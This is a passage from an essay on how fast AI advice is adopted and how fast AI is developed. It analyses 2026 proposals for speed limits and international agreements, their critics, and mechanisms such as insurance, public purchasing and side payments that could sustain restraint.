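The other figures are less reassuring than they look. More than half of employees use AI although three-quarters of businesses do not. This is partly because most businesses are very small and most employees work for larger ones. But employees can also consult a chatbot without waiting for their employer's decision, so many people in an organisation that is slow to adopt AI may already follow AI advice. None of these surveys measures how often people act on recommendations they can't check. A manager who lets AI choose whom to dismiss is counted as a user in the same way as someone who uses it to tidy up emails.

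Averages also hide the places where speed matters most. Slow adoption by hairdressers does not protect against hasty adoption by a power company. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming part of how American critical infrastructure works, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

### What slow adoption provides by itself

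If organisations adopt AI advice slowly anyway, they get two of the four selection benefits without deliberate testing, at least for a while. When only a quarter of businesses have adopted something, a failure affects only that quarter, and the others still know how to work in the old way.

Slow adoption is much worse at filtering out errors. Computing firms adopt first, and they differ so much from farms and restaurants that comparing them reveals little about the advice. Few firms record which of their decisions came from an AI system, and fewer would publish the ones that went wrong. Late adopters may follow because a consultant told them to, without having seen any results.

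Fit to local conditions falls somewhere in between. An organisation that takes three years to introduce a system has time to adjust it to its own work, but it learns nothing about the system if it spends those years waiting for a budget.

So slow adoption by default mostly means delay, with a fallback. Getting more from it would take fairly little effort. A health ministry could ask every clinic to record when it began to follow a recommendation and for which patients. Researchers could then compare clinics before and after they switched, which would give weaker evidence than a lottery but far better evidence than none.

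Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can buy valuable time. They object to treating existing institutions as fixed and making every technology fit them, and cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example. In medicine, they want people who observe that clinical trials take years to also ask how to make testing faster. The same question applies to trials of AI advice, because shortening a trial from two years to one halves what its participants lose to rivals.

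### The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

In 2026 people with a stake in the AI race asked for help in slowing it. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. On 29 September the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

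On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new model before using it to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the government could also block training or releases. Also on 30 November, OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

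Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Britain will seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20. His office says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea.

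Anthropic's own conduct shows how strong the competitive pressure is. It has adopted a 14-day waiting period, well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), attributes the difference to the need to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this is "very substantial" when US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer leads by three months, a six-week delay takes up nearly half of that lead, and a 90-day delay would take up all of it.

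But a company did slow down without a law, contrary to the simplest form of the objection. Amodei attributes this to a "race to the top", in which good practices help a company recruit. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. Competition for staff can therefore spread restraint as well as haste. The evidence is one executive's account of his own firm, and Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

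### The critics

Sacks calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. The arithmetic supports him if the rules apply to everybody. A $2 million audit costs a company with $10 billion in revenue 0.02 per cent of that revenue, and a company with $5 million 40 per cent. A revenue threshold like New York's removes most of this problem, but it also leaves out small models that people can download and alter, which worry safety advocates too. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks considers the fears a panic and leaves safety to the developers.

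Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts the proposals for a different reason. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. A leader does gain more than its rivals from a rule that freezes everyone's position. This is a good reason for someone else to write the rule, but it doesn't suggest that a slower race would be worse.

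Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so a race to reach them isn't worth it if it also speeds up the race to superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into making society resilient. They complain that some of the industry's strongest critics share its belief that capabilities decide everything, and so focus on slowing capabilities.

### Development and adoption

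All these proposals are about the pace of development. Even if every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, a ministry could still put an existing model's advice into every school next year. Likewise, a careful staged rollout in schools wouldn't stop a developer from using its newest model to build a better one.

AI development is easier to control than adoption, because a handful of companies train the most advanced models and evaluators can work in their offices, while adoption involves millions of people. But a country that slows adoption in its schools loses little ground in the race to build AI, so it needs less cooperation from rivals.

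Slower development would help trials of AI advice in one way, by leaving the tested model less out of date when the results arrive. If developers replace their models every four months, a two-year trial ends with results for a model that is six versions old. A 90-day wait would stretch the interval to seven months at most, so the model would still be replaced about three times during the trial. The ministry would do better to insist that the developer keep the tested version available.

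Waits of this length give evaluators time to examine a model, but they are far too short to test advice on diet or schooling.

### What could hold restraint in place

Rivals will keep an agreement only if breaking it wouldn't leave them better off. Suppose two countries agree to wait for trial results before adopting AI advice on some matter, and this is worth 1 unit a year to each of them for the next six years. A country that secretly breaks the agreement gets 3 units a year until the other finds out, after which neither gets anything more from it. Keeping the agreement is worth 6 units in total, so a country gains by cheating if it can hide it for more than two years. Evaluators inside AI companies would expose cheating on training rules much sooner. Large-scale adoption is also hard to hide, because a country can't secretly change the curriculum of a million children, although a minister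 can still consult a chatbot in private.

Voluntary agreements among companies are weaker than laws. Amodei says that only a law can ensure that every company complies. VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after his first essay, there was still no new law and no real enforcement.

A licensing board can forbid everyone in a profession to use untested AI advice, so a doctor who waits doesn't lose patients to a less careful colleague. The rule doesn't apply abroad, however, and patients can ask a chatbot themselves. Established professionals may also use the board to keep out a cheaper competitor that works well. Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on legal advice from AI as an example of defending the status quo.

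Insurance could make restraint profitable. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could also price the risk of following ordinary AI advice. Suppose a hospital group wants to follow a recommendation that has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million loss. Insurance would cost at least $5 million a year. If the chance were 1 per cent for advice that had passed a trial, insurance would cost about $1 million a year, and the saving of about $4 million would exceed a $3 million yearly gain from adopting the advice before a trial.

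Insurers would have trouble covering hospitals that share a model. If a thousand hospitals each have an independent 1 per cent annual risk of a claim, about ten make a claim in a typical year. If they all follow the same model, there may be no claims for decades and then a thousand at once, which could bankrupt the insurer. The insurer would therefore have a commercial reason to charge less to hospitals whose advisers err on different cases. But it would need data on how closely advisers' errors are correlated, and nobody has that data for most kinds of advice.

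Governments can also use their position as buyers. A state that runs schools and hospitals can refuse to pay for advice that hasn't been through a trial, without losing its schools to a rival. Public purchasing seems the most promising way to start, because it needs neither a treaty nor a new regulator. But it doesn't restrain private firms, which face the strongest pressure to hurry.

Finally, those who gain from early adoption could pay those who wait. Suppose ten equally rich towns agree that nine will follow a recommendation and one, chosen by lot, will keep the old practice. If the recommendation raises income by 3 per cent, each of the nine can pay the tenth 0.3 per cent of its original income, and all ten end up 2.7 per cent better off. They give up a tenth of the benefit, but they can still compare the two practices and return to the old one if the new one fails. Sharing gains in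 this way would amount to lower enmity in the race model, where lower enmity cut the risk for five teams from 60 to 20 per cent when no team knew its own capability or any other's.

The towns have to make the deal before the lottery, because afterwards the nine have less reason to pay. The deal also won't work if the advice only helps its followers take customers from one another, as with ten supermarkets competing for the same shoppers, because then there is no joint gain to share.

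### Rivalry and agreement

The proposals for testing AI advice have two conflicting requirements, that groups differ and compete and that the same groups agree to wait. Based on the race model, Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams to reduce the danger. But merging five towns' school systems into two would leave three fewer places to discover a mistake.

An agreement can itself become a kind of monoculture. If all the countries in a compact test AI advice by the same rule, and the rule doesn't cover some kind of harm, they will all miss that harm. A country outside the compact might notice it, so it is useful for some countries to stay out, although their absence makes the agreement harder to keep.

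The conflict is milder if groups agree on a few rules and compete within them. Football clubs all play matches of the same length and still try hard to win. Towns could agree to measure results in the same way, publish failures and help whoever comes last, while each chose which advice to follow. Restraint is also easier if success brings admiration and imitation, because a losing town can copy the winner and recover. If the winner gains the right to take over the loser's land, few towns will risk waiting for advice to be tested.

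The programmer Vitalik Buterin has called for cultures to improve and compete without violence, and on more than how quickly their ideas go viral. In 2023 he helped gather about 200 people for two months in an experimental community called Zuzalu. Later gatherings became shorter and more generic, and Buterin now argues for permanent sites.

In *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix*, Robin Hanson replies that such efforts are nowhere near enough. Small groups can easily vary their food and clothes, but varying attitudes to family, fertility, war and democracy takes much larger groups. These attitudes also often make sense only as part of a package, so nobody can test them one at a time. Hanson thinks experimenting with them would require many new cults that last for generations, and that even a hundred times more variety than Buterin could plausibly inspire would be too little. His best prediction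 is that the attempt will fail and that the descendants of groups such as the Amish will replace the present civilisation.

Most trials of AI advice need far less separation than this. Testing a reading programme only requires a few districts to differ in one practice for some years. Hanson's doubt applies fully to advice that would slowly change how people marry, raise children or think about death, because the groups that differ would have to stay apart for longer than any government or treaty is likely to last. He is more hopeful about experiments in governance, because people can more easily see which change produced which result. He thinks a better form of government might then find ways to restore cultural variety, though he still considers this a long shot.
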